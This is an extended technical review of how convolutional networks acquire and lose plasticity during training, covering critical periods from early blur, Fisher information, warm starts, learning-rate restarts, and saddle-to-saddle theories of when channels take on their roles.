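Achille and colleagues also published pictures of All-CNN's first-layer filters. After ordinary training, many filters had abrupt changes between neighbouring weights, which makes them sensitive to fine detail. After training on blurred images alone, all the filters were smooth. They were also smooth in a network that switched to clean images after the critical period and trained on them for 160 epochs.

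Chowers and Weiss's formula, in which weights on weak image components grow slowly, suggests a partial explanation. Blurring reduces the strength of fine detail almost to zero, so the corresponding weights hardly grow until the blur ends. Suppose that in 160 epochs of ordinary training such a weight would reach 90% of its limit. With All-CNN's learning-rate schedule, the formula gives these values after 160 clean epochs:

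| Blur ends at epoch | Learning rate at that point, relative to the start | Weight reached, relative to its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 20 | 54% | 71% |
| 40 | 30% | 49% |
| 60 | 16% | 31% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% |

Smooth filters could therefore persist because the steps became too small, even if the filters kept their full ability to change. But this can't be the full explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, where the formula predicts the same growth during the clean epochs however long the blur lasted.

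All-CNN's filters are only 3×3 pixels, and the evidence about them consists of pictures. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) measured much larger filters in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*. They trained a version of AlexNet with 48 first-layer filters of 22×22 pixels on blurred greyscale versions of ImageNet for 100 epochs, then on the original images for another 100. They computed each filter's average spatial frequency, weighted by each frequency's strength in the filter. The filters were tuned to lower frequencies and contained less colour than those of networks trained only on the original images.

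This difference appeared with all five random initializations at a constant learning rate of 0.001, and doubling the number of clean epochs gave similar results. It also appeared when the learning rate started at 0.02 and was halved whenever progress stalled, although that rate may already have been low by epoch 100. Vogelsang and colleagues compared the finished networks' filters as groups, so we don't know how much any one filter changed after the blur ended.

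Early blur has a less consistent effect on what a network can do. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained an AlexNet on images whose blur they reduced in steps over 40 epochs, then on sharp images for 20 more. The network ended up hardly better at recognizing blurred images than one that had never seen any. It presumably recognized them well at first and then lost this ability, even as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes a similar result by Avberšek and colleagues, whose networks stayed better at recognizing blurred images only if some blurred images remained in the training set.

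*Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) reports that networks trained on blurred images first kept larger filters, but were no more accurate than networks trained on a random mixture of blurred and sharp images. This is evidence against a hypothesis from research on human infants that poor early eyesight is useful because it encourages the visual system to combine information over larger areas. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) contrasts this hypothesis with Achille and colleagues' findings.

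### Fisher information and the loss of plasticity

Achille and colleagues explain critical periods by a change in how much the network's output depends on its weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information matrix,

tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to class y for image x. The average runs over the training images, with each label y drawn at random from the network's own probabilities. If a small change in the weights would greatly alter these probabilities, the trace is large. If a weight contributes little to it, one could alter or remove that weight with little effect.

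In an ordinary run, the trace rose sharply while accuracy was climbing and then fell, though accuracy kept improving slightly. Blur did the most lasting damage in the epochs when Fisher information was high. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network first builds strong connections and then removes redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganize itself. They call this a loss of information plasticity.

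The distribution of Fisher information across layers fits this account. In ordinary training, All-CNN's middle layers contained most of it. When the images were blurred until epoch 100, the top layers contained most of it, and this hardly changed after the blur ended. When the blur ended earlier, some of the information moved back to the middle layers.

However, Fisher information can also fall simply because a network becomes more confident. For example, if a network has a single weight w and gives the first of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), its Fisher information for input x is x²p(1 − p). For x = 1, this falls from 0.25 to about 0.01 as training raises p from 0.5 to 0.99, even though the weight has grown. A similar effect probably contributes to the fall in real networks, which become very confident about their training images, so the fall alone doesn't show that they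 have removed connections or lost the ability to change.

Fisher information also reveals little about what a unit responds to, because the output can depend just as strongly on a layer's weights whether its filters respond to coarse or fine detail. Achille and colleagues describe the lowest layers as virtually untouched by blur according to this measure, although their pictures show that the first-layer filters had visibly changed.

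### Regularization early and late

A missing regularizer can act like an early defect. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested this with two common ways of reducing overfitting, weight decay and data augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training pictures). They trained ResNet-18 and All-CNN for 200 epochs and switched one of these regularizers on or off partway through.

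Switching off either regularizer after about 100 epochs did no harm. Delaying weight decay until epoch 50 raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though the network trained with it for the remaining 150 epochs. The weights kept changing after the switch, so training had not stopped. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that regularization works by guiding early training towards a good region, not by changing which solution is best at the end.

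They also applied weight decay for only 50 epochs. This raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points if the window started at epoch 0, 1.39 points at epoch 25 and 0.24 points at epoch 50. But weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which again fell by 3% per epoch, so it shrank them only 22% as much in the last window as in the first. This explains some of the drop in benefit, but probably not all of it, because the benefit fell further, to about 13% of its value in the first window. An experiment with a constant learning rate avoided this problem, but its networks trained too poorly to give a clear result, with almost twice the usual test error.

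Data augmentation also had much the same effect in any window, so there is no single point in training after which every intervention stops working. Nor does Fisher information have a consistent relationship with accuracy. In Golatkar and colleagues' networks, a higher peak in Fisher information went with better final accuracy (a correlation of 0.92), whereas Achille and colleagues' networks trained on blurred images had more Fisher information and were less accurate.

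Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to find the end of the critical period automatically. They tracked the cosine distance between a network's current and initial weights, and stopped compute-intensive data augmentation when the curve's slope fell to 45° on axes scaled to their maximum values. This cut training time by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. The stopping rule is useful but poor evidence of a critical period, because any smooth curve that runs from one corner of the scaled plot to the opposite one has an average slope of 45° and must therefore have that slope somewhere.

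### Competition between pathways in a linear network

A falling learning rate cannot explain a critical period that occurs when the rate is constant. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found one in networks without nonlinearities. Their first model has two pathways, A and B, like two eyes. Each pathway multiplies the input by D weight matrices in turn, and the network adds the results.

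Suppose the correct output contains a feature of strength S, and let a and b be the two pathways' contributions to it. For small starting weights of equal size in every layer, their equations reduce to

da/dt = D · a^(2 − 2/D) · (S − a − b)

db/dt = D · b^(2 − 2/D) · (S − a − b).

The last factor is the part of the feature that the network hasn't yet learned. Both pathways depend on it, so whatever one learns leaves less for the other. With D = 2, each contribution also grows in proportion to its own size, so the ratio a/b stays constant while both are learning.

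A temporary defect in one pathway can therefore have a permanent effect. Let S = 1, with both contributions starting at 0.01. The researchers prevent B from learning until A has reached 0.1, then let both learn freely. The final contributions depend on the number of layers:

| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
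| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With one layer, B nearly catches up with A, but with more layers A's small early lead grows until A takes over almost completely. Once a + b = S, the error and its gradient are zero, so neither pathway changes any further. A higher learning rate wouldn't help, because it only multiplies the gradient.

Kleinman and colleagues confirmed this in a four-layer version trained at a constant rate. When they blocked B for the first 150 epochs, A learned all the features. When the block started at epoch 400, it affected only features the network had not yet learned, and when it started at epoch 750, it had almost no effect. They also blocked B at the start while permanently preventing A from learning one feature. B later learned only that feature. Networks with ReLU or tanh units behaved similarly.

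The two-pathway network always ends up computing the same function, so the early defect changes how it divides the computation between its pathways but not how well it performs. To study effects on performance, Kleinman and colleagues trained deep linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100×100 matrix from 2,000 known ones. The networks trained first on a matrix built from ten underlying patterns, then on one built from five. A long enough first stage raised the final error on the missing entries, and raised it more in deeper networks.

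Such a network learns strong patterns first, as in Benjamin and colleagues' experiments, so it tends to find a simple solution when it starts from small weights. After the first task, it contains too many patterns, and 2,000 known entries aren't enough to make it discard the extra ones. With 4,000 entries, it recovered completely. The learning rate was constant throughout. A critical period can therefore occur without biology or nonlinear units, and in this model it also depends on the later data allowing more than one solution.

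The same could apply to blurred images. By the time the blur ends, a network may have learned to classify most training images from coarse shapes and memorized the rest. Little error would then remain on clean images for new filters to correct. Early training on noise would interfere less, since what the network memorizes from noise probably doesn't help it classify real photographs.

### Warm starts and a restarted learning rate

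Training first on a clean subset of the data can also reduce later accuracy. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training images until it had learned them, then continued with all of them. This warm start gave 51.7% validation accuracy, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the images from a random start. (Both figures are low because the learning rate was small and there was no data augmentation.) Both networks fitted the training images equally well. Even a few epochs on the smaller set lowered validation accuracy somewhat. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost only about one percentage point from warm starting.

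Pawlak treats warm-starting as another early defect. Training ResNet-18 first on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set, caused a larger lasting loss than training it first on blurred images. Missing visual detail doesn't easily explain this, because the 1,000 images were clear. The result is more consistent with the idea that overfitting the early data makes later learning difficult.

Pawlak's main result is the most serious challenge to the idea that early defects do permanent damage. He first replicated the blur experiment, with the learning rate starting at 0.1 and falling by 3% per epoch, and found the same kind of lasting loss. He then repeated it but reset the learning rate to 0.1 when the blur ended. This almost closed the gap with a network trained on clean images from the start. After a warm start, the reset closed the gap completely.

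Resetting the learning rate to higher values gave higher final accuracy, while resetting it to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs made the gap larger. The ordinary schedule would still have been at about 0.054 after 20 epochs and 0.030 after 40, so resetting to 0.001 was a large cut. This also explains why the constant-rate experiment of Achille and colleagues was not a sufficient test, since they removed the fall in the learning rate by keeping it low throughout.

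Pawlak's evidence comes from one architecture and one small dataset, and the restart worked less well when only some classes had been defective. In that case, the trained network often assigned images from the clean classes to the defective ones. It's unclear whether a restart would work as well on ImageNet, where the filters are larger and training takes far longer.

### Fixed, or hard to change?

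Pawlak's result implies that the damage done to ResNet-18 early in training is mostly reversible. Under an ordinary learning-rate schedule, the network adapts poorly because its steps are small and what it has already learned leaves little error to correct. A high learning rate makes the steps larger and noisier, which can move the network away from its old solution even when the average gradient is small.

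The restart may work by erasing the old solution instead of repairing it. If the learning rate falls from 0.1 again over the next 160 epochs, the clean phase differs from ordinary training only in its initial weights. The small remaining gap would then mean that weights trained on blurred images are almost as good a starting point as random ones. Ash and Adams found direct evidence of erasure after warm starts. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap between warm-started and new networks, but the warm-started networks then took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights correlated only weakly with the warm-start weights.

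They also found a way to keep more of the early learning. Before continuing training, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. Moderate shrinking largely removed the disadvantage of a warm start but hardly changed the network's predictions, so a network can apparently become adaptable again without first losing what it has learned. One likely reason is that batch normalization makes a layer's output insensitive to the size of its weights, while smaller weights change direction faster at a given learning rate. Halving the weights has roughly the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate.

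The evidence doesn't settle whether early defects in first-layer filters are permanent. The smooth filters in All-CNN and the low-frequency filters in AlexNet persisted at low or falling learning rates, when filters would be expected to be hard to change. Nobody has shown that they persist after a restart. Pawlak measured only accuracy, which could recover either because the filters change or because later layers learn to extract fine detail from the outputs of smooth filters. The second explanation is plausible for 3×3 filters, since even frozen random ones worked well on CIFAR-10.

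### Measuring units after recovery

A critical period concerns a network's final accuracy, whereas commitment concerns a single unit's role, and either can occur without the other. In the two-pathway linear network, the early defect permanently determines which pathway carries a feature but doesn't affect the final output. A network could also lose accuracy permanently while its units continued to exchange roles, if every arrangement it reached was equally poor.

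The study that comes closest to connecting the two is Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022), in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*. They fed the left and right halves of CIFAR-10 images into separate pathways of a ResNet-18, which joined partway through the network. For the first t epochs they blurred only the right half, and then they trained on clean images for 180 more. Afterwards, they measured how much each unit in the last layer before the classifier depended on either side:

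(V_left − V_right) / (V_left + V_right).

V_left is the variance of the unit's response when the left half changes and the right half stays the same, and V_right is the reverse. A unit with variances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, and one that depends equally on both sides scores 0.

After ordinary training, most scores were near 0. After a long enough early blur, nearly all units depended only on the left half, even though both halves had been clean for 180 epochs. Accuracy fell much less, because the left half alone was often enough to identify the object. A similar pattern appeared at a constant learning rate of 0.0005, which is again very low.

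In another version, both halves were sharp but came from different images during the early epochs. The units then divided into two groups, one for each side, and they stayed divided after the researchers restored matching halves. Again, the effect on the units was much clearer than the effect on accuracy, so measuring only accuracy would have underestimated the lasting effect of early training.

These measurements show that early data can have a lasting effect on what units respond to, but they don't show whether individual units kept their roles. Kleinman and colleagues pooled the scores of all units after recovery. A unit that depended on the left half when the blur ended might have changed its preferred class or texture many times since. Vogelsang and colleagues' filter measurements have the same limitation.

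No published study seems to have followed individual filters or units from the end of a defect through recovery. Researchers could do this by training a network on blurred images until epoch 60, then training two copies of it on clean images, one at the low learning rate already reached and the other with the learning rate schedule restarted. At closely spaced checkpoints, they would record each first-layer filter's spatial frequency and orientation, and each deeper unit's responses to a fixed set of sharp images.

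If a filter stayed smooth in the first copy but gained fine detail in the second, it was hard to change at a low learning rate. If accuracy recovered in the second copy while the filters stayed smooth, the later layers had compensated for them. Restarting the learning rate in a third copy while still training it on blurred images would show how much of the change came from the restart. The checkpoints would also show whether each filter changed within a few hundred steps or over many epochs.

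## Do convolutional channels behave as two-layer theory predicts?

The teacher network makes two-layer theory exact, but an image classifier has no teacher. Testing the theory on a classifier therefore requires a substitute for the student-teacher overlaps, even with closely spaced checkpoints.

### Substitutes for the teacher

The simplest substitute is a filter's similarity to its own final state,

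c(t) = w(t)·w(T) / (‖w(t)‖ · ‖w(T)‖),

where w(t) is the filter's list of weights at step t and T is the last step. This gives every filter its own curve and requires only one training run. But c(t) must equal 1 at the last checkpoint whatever the filter has learned, so only the shape of the curve is informative.

Even the shape of the c(t) curve can mislead. If a filter starts near zero and takes independent random steps of equal size, c(t) is about √(t/T), which is 0.5 after a quarter of the run and 0.9 after 81% of it, although the filter has learned nothing. With the falling learning rate that Fel and colleagues used, the same random walk reaches 0.995 by epoch 30 of 90, so it would look like a filter that settled in the first third of training. The measure also does not detect roles that a filter gained and later lost, since an intermediate role need not resemble the final one.

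Another option is to compare the filters in a layer with each other. On the symmetric plateau of a narrow student, the cosine between two units is close to 1, and it falls when they specialize. But an ordinary convolutional layer starts with random filters, so its cosines are already small. For 64 filters of 27 weights each (3×3 pixels in three colours), the root-mean-square cosine is about 0.19 at initialization. No arrangement of these filters can bring it below about 0.15, so it can fall only slightly. A rise would be more informative, because the theory predicts that interchangeable units first become more alike.

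Two filters with the same stripes in different places can also have a low cosine similarity. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) avoids this by comparing only how strongly each spatial frequency appears in the two sets of weights. These strengths can't be negative, so two large, unrelated random filters score about 0.79 on this measure instead of 0.

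A second trained network can also stand in for the teacher. For each channel, one would look for the unit in the second network whose responses correlate best with the channel's, much as Dravid and colleagues did to find Rosetta neurons in trained models. But picking the best match inflates the score. When a random filter is compared with 64 candidate filters of 27 weights each, the best cosine is typically almost 0.5.

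Each channel's partner can instead be chosen once, at the end of training, and the pair followed back through the checkpoints. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in a teacher-student network, labeling each student unit by the teacher unit it overlaps most at the end. In an image classifier, this would remove the inflation from early checkpoints but not from the last one. A channel whose role doesn't occur in the second network would also seem never to specialize.

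### Units that come to respond to a small region

Some experiments fall between teacher-student models and real image classifiers. Ingrosso and Goldt generated 28×28 images from a random process that treats all positions alike, and gave them sharp edges. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish images with fine structure from those with coarse structure, with over 98% accuracy. About half of the units ended with large weights in only one small region of the image. The others developed wave patterns across the whole image.

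To follow each unit, they used the inverse participation ratio,

IPR = Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²,

where the sums run over the unit's weights. If n weights have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n. It therefore rises from near zero towards 1 as a unit's weights become concentrated on fewer inputs.

In a smaller network with eight units and 400 inputs, the weights began to localize after roughly 40,000 training steps. Until then, the network's error matched that of a network trained on blurrier Gaussian images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The units apparently learned from these correlations first and from the edges later. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained only on the Gaussian images, no unit became localized.

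The units thus changed only after a clear delay, but it's less certain how abruptly they did so. Ingrosso and Goldt plot each unit's ratio over time but don't quantify how long the rise takes. Their simplified equation for a single unit contains a term that depends on the cube of the weights and drives localization. Such a term starts small and grows quickly, so one would expect the change to accelerate.

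The classic equations of two-layer theory treat each unit's weighted sum as Gaussian. In the same experiments, predictions based on this assumption matched the network's error at first but failed when the weights began to localize. The theory can therefore stop working just when units acquire their roles.

Ingrosso and Goldt fixed the output weights in their main experiments. When they trained both layers of a network with 20 hidden units, several units became localized early, but their weights later developed an additional wave pattern. The localized units kept their form when the output weights were fixed. This difference matters for image classifiers, which train all their layers.

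In one of their experiments, they trained a single unit on batches of ten examples for about 24,000 steps. Its localized region sometimes drifted slowly across the input and sometimes jumped to a new place or changed sign. The data favoured no particular position, so the noise from small batches was enough to move it. Convolutional filters can't move across the whole image, but the stripes in a filter could shift or change sign for a similar reason. Two-layer convolutional networks trained on a one-dimensional version of the task did learn filters much like the localized weights.

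Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, investigated which images cause localization. The decisive property was the excess kurtosis of the pixel values,

κ = ⟨x⁴⟩ / ⟨x²⟩² − 3,

where x is a pixel's value measured from its mean. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, −2 for pixels that are black or white equally often, and positive if extreme values are unusually common. A single ReLU unit developed localized weights when κ was sufficiently negative and wave patterns when it was positive. With negative κ, a group of neighbouring weights that is already large grows disproportionately fast.

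Across 30 random starts, the initial weights hardly affected whether a unit became localized, but they did affect where it localized. In 26 of 28 runs on images with only two pixel values, an equation for early training correctly predicted the position of the largest weight. Random initialization plays a similar role in teacher-student models.

These results don't carry over directly to edge-like filters. Lufkin and colleagues used only synthetic images, and their units did not become selective for orientation. When they also trained the output weights, localization was weaker and some units did not localize.

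### Kernels recruited in stages

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general reason to expect sudden changes that doesn't require a teacher. Suppose a network with one filter, or kernel, has learned as much as it can. A network with 50 kernels can compute the same function if all its kernels are multiples of that one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for suitable multiples, the gradient is also zero in the larger network. Most of these points are saddles, where the loss still falls in some direction.

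They also prove that units whose incoming and outgoing weights are exact multiples of each other stay that way during training. A large network close to this state therefore behaves like a smaller one for a while. It approaches the smaller network's best solution, which is a saddle point for the large network, and stays nearby before escaping. It then behaves like a network with one more kernel.

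They demonstrated this in a tiny convolutional network. Its input has four numbers, and each of its 50 kernels has two weights, which it applies to the first pair of numbers and then to the second. The network had to learn the function

y = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/√5.

The first pair needs equal weights, while the second needs weights of opposite sign, so no single kernel suits both. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. With or without a ReLU, the loss fell, plateaued, and then fell again. During the plateau, the kernels were multiples of one another, so the network had only one effective kernel, but at the end it had two.

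For the version without a ReLU, one can calculate how far apart the two stages are. Early in training, the weights grow exponentially in two directions, at rates of about 1.03 and 0.58 in suitable units of time. If the components in both directions start at 10⁻⁶, the slower one has reached only about 0.0025 when the faster one reaches 1. If both start at 0.1, the slower one has reached about 0.37 by then, which leaves little time for a plateau between the stages.

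An effective kernel is not the same as a channel. In this experiment, all 50 channels took part in the first stage, and in the ReLU version they formed two groups in the second. Channels would become selective one at a time in networks whose hidden responses depend on the square of the weights, because the unit with the largest initial weights grows first. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that ReLU networks behave more like linear ones. If so, it makes sense to look for groups of channels that change together when the loss drops.

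Depth may determine where such groups appear. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how fully connected networks first escape from near-zero weights. Along the fastest escape route, the units in deeper layers have nearly proportional weights, and the weights are closer to proportional the deeper the layer. The earliest layers can be more varied. In one of the paper's examples, the first layer uses two independent directions while every later layer uses one. Varied filters in the first layer are therefore not evidence against a plateau elsewhere in the network.

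Zhang and colleagues identify two conditions for learning in stages. The weights must start close to a state in which the network behaves like one too small for the task, and each time training leaves such a state, it must move to one with only a few more effective units. They analyze training in two-layer networks, but saw similar stages in simulations of deeper ones, including one with a convolutional ReLU layer.

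They also trained fully connected networks with 1,000 hidden units on real data, to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, again starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The loss still had clear plateaus, and the middle one was longer for digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 3 and 5, than for 0 and 1.

### What shortens the plateau in practice

A common rule for initializing weights gives a filter with 27 weights a standard deviation of √(2/27) ≈ 0.27, about 270,000 times that in the small convolutional experiment. As Zhang and colleagues increased the initial weights, the plateaus gradually shortened, though the networks still learned approximately simpler solutions first.

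The effect of small initial weights depends on how many layers have them. Suppose r layers start at the same small size v. The gradient for each contains the product of the others, so v grows at a rate proportional to v^(r−1). If the constant of proportionality is 1, this gives the following times:

| Layers that start small | Growth rate | Time from v = 0.01 to v = 1 | Share of that time spent above v = 0.1 |
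|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 91% |
| 2 | v | 4.6 | 50% |
| 3 | v² | 99 | 9% |
| 4 | v³ | 5,000 | 1% |

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves this dependence of the first escape time on initial size for deep, fully connected networks with smooth activation functions and one output. Several layers with small initial weights can therefore produce a very long wait and then a very abrupt change. But with the common rule, a filter's weight vector has a length of about √2, so no layer starts small in this sense.

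Batch normalization makes the initial size of the weights matter even less, because a channel's output then barely depends on it. Shortcuts also help a network avoid long delays in learning. Among Zhang and colleagues' four-layer networks, those whose shortcut skipped more layers learned faster, because the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned.

Small filters shorten the wait for another reason. In two-layer theory, the time that the difference d between a unit's overlaps takes to grow from d₀ to a visible 0.5 is proportional to ln(0.5/d₀). If d₀ is the typical overlap of two random vectors of N numbers, about 1/√N, the formula gives:

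| Filter | Weights | Typical random overlap | Logarithm | Share of the wait before d reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, 3 input channels | 27 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 7×7, 3 input channels | 147 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 3×3, 64 input channels | 576 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 35% |
| 3×3, 512 input channels | 4,608 | 0.015 | 3.5 | 54% |

With d₀ = 0.01, the logarithm was 3.9. For a filter of 27 weights it is about 1, so the wait is a quarter as long and the difference is never too small to see. This is a rough estimate, since the formula describes two sigmoidal units with independent random inputs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, which tends to make the responses of random filters overlap even more. Deeper layers are a better place to look for a plateau than a first layer of 3×3 filters.

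The data can make a plateau hard to see, or it can cause one. Yuki Yoshida and Masato Okada showed in 2019 that the plateau depends strongly on the covariance of the inputs, and that it can be hard to see when the covariance has small, widely spread eigenvalues. Patches of natural images have widely spread eigenvalues because a few smooth patterns account for most of their variation. In Zhang and colleagues' linear networks, however, plateaus between stages occur because some directions correlate with the correct output more strongly than others. When Zhang and colleagues made these correlations equal, only the initial plateau remained.

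In Rawal and DeWeese's theory, the first escape time is inversely proportional to the overall correlation between inputs and outputs. Chowers and Weiss found that single image components had almost no correlation with the labels in CIFAR-10. Natural images might therefore lengthen the first escape time in networks with very small initial weights, even if they shorten a plateau caused by interchangeable units.

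The effect of width also varies between models. Adding units hardly changed the plateaus in Zhang and colleagues' linear networks, but it shortened them in networks with squared weights, where the largest initial values are closer together in wider networks. In the classic teacher-student equations, the plateau gets longer when both teacher and student have more units.

The optimizer also affects the order of learning. Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, changes each update so that the weights move about equally fast in strong and weak directions. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares the two in linear networks. Gradient descent learns the directions one by one, strongest first, and slows down near a saddle before each, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once and avoids the saddles.

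They also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, adding to each image a bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The network relied on the digit's shape alone for longer with gradient descent than with Muon before it began to use the pixel. This test measured what the whole network relied on, not what single channels responded to. The studies of class selectivity and channel roles mostly used variants of gradient descent, so Muon can't explain why they found no long plateau. But Muon is a poor choice for new experiments that look for such a plateau.

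### The four predictions

The theory's prediction of a plateau early in training fits the evidence least well. ResNet-20 reached more than half of its final accuracy in the first epoch, and ResNet-50's class selectivity had clearly risen after 0.2% of the run. These results contradict a plateau lasting much of training, but one of a few hundred steps is still possible. ResNet-20's gradients shrank until about step 200 and then grew again, as they would if the network approached a saddle and left it. But gradients can also shrink for other reasons, and nobody has tested whether the filters became more alike during those steps.

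A plateau could also come later. When Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights in only a few directions, the loss fell at once and reached its plateaus afterwards. Someone who looked only at the first few hundred steps would miss such plateaus.

No study has measured both the transition and the plateau before it for the same channels, so the prediction that the transition is short compared with the plateau remains untested. For small first-layer filters, the theory predicts little difference between the two durations, so a gradual change there would be compatible with it. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a gradual change in a layer whose filters have thousands of weights.

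The prediction that units differentiate together or in a few steps has some support. Class selectivity rose in all four modules of ResNet-50 during the first epoch, and in VGG16 four-fifths of the growth in the diversity of roles occurred in the first five epochs. These results make it unlikely that first commitments were spread evenly over the whole run, but they do not show whether the channels changed in groups. The prediction also rules out little in a wide layer, since 200 escapes at slightly different times would look much like continuous change.

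The evidence goes against the prediction that units keep their roles, at least in its simple form. Nearly all units in two small ResNets changed their preferred class at least once, and average class selectivity fell in three of ResNet-50's four modules after its early peak. Some units also moved from textures to objects. But preferred orientations stayed stable in a network with topographic maps, and many of the changes in class preference may have happened in the first epoch, before the units had clear roles.

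Two-layer theory may still be correct about two-layer networks but fail for convolutional channels because its assumptions do not hold there. A specialized student unit is stable when its inputs keep the same statistics and the output layer keeps using it in the same way. In a deep network, earlier layers keep changing a channel's inputs, and later layers keep changing how they use its output. Ingrosso and Goldt's localized units became less stable when just one other layer was learning.

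### The case for sudden commitment

Most published curves show averages over many channels, at checkpoints that are often an epoch or more apart. They would look the same even if every channel acquired its role within a few hundred steps, so their lack of visible jumps is weak evidence against sudden commitment.

There is also positive evidence. Wang and colleagues found that a language model's smooth loss consisted of short drops on individual tokens. The early rise in ResNet-50's class selectivity was sharp even in the module averages, which is hard to explain unless many channels changed at about the same time. Ingrosso and Goldt's single unit jumped between positions with no change in the data or learning rate.

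The mechanism doesn't depend on the details of a teacher-student model either. Zhang and colleagues' results on saddles apply to any layer whose units are interchangeable, including convolutional layers. Rawal and DeWeese cite experiments in which researchers varied the initial weights or a related scale and saw stepwise loss curves in supervised convolutional networks. Larger initial weights might blur the steps in the total loss while single channels still change quickly, each at a slightly different time.

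The weakness of this case is that nobody has shown a typical channel doing this in an ordinary image classifier.

### The case for drift

Channels could mostly drift even if a lot happens in the first epoch, since random filters have no roles and almost any learning will quickly give them some. As channels move from these early roles to their final ones, the conditions for sudden change are mostly missing. Ordinary networks start with large weights, and many have batch normalization and shortcuts. Their channels also already differ by the end of the first epoch, so there is no symmetry left to break.

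Later changes also look like drift. Units in VGG16 kept moving on Park and colleagues' map long after the overall diversity of roles had levelled off. When an AlexNet changed tasks, most of the units with new labels moved to a related concept, as one would expect if their weights changed gradually.

Most of the apparent jumps have simpler explanations, such as near-ties between a unit's top images, a concept map that exaggerates small changes in similarity, or a cut in the learning rate. In the first layer, a linear model without any plateau reproduces the final energy profile well.

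This case also has a gap, because a channel can switch quickly between related roles. It could go from dark circles to dark eyes in 300 steps. Slow average movement between distant checkpoints could also be the sum of many small jumps, as in the unit that both drifted and jumped.

Researchers could decide between the two cases by changing the initial weights of a network without batch normalization. If commitment is an escape from a symmetric plateau, making the weights ten times smaller should delay it by about 2.3 time constants, or longer if several layers start small. In the two-layer model, the visible part of the change would take just as long as before. A role that forms gradually over tens of epochs should not show this pattern. Researchers would need to save checkpoints every few dozen steps, follow every channel in a layer, and compare the durations of the changes with those from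 random walks under the same learning-rate schedule.
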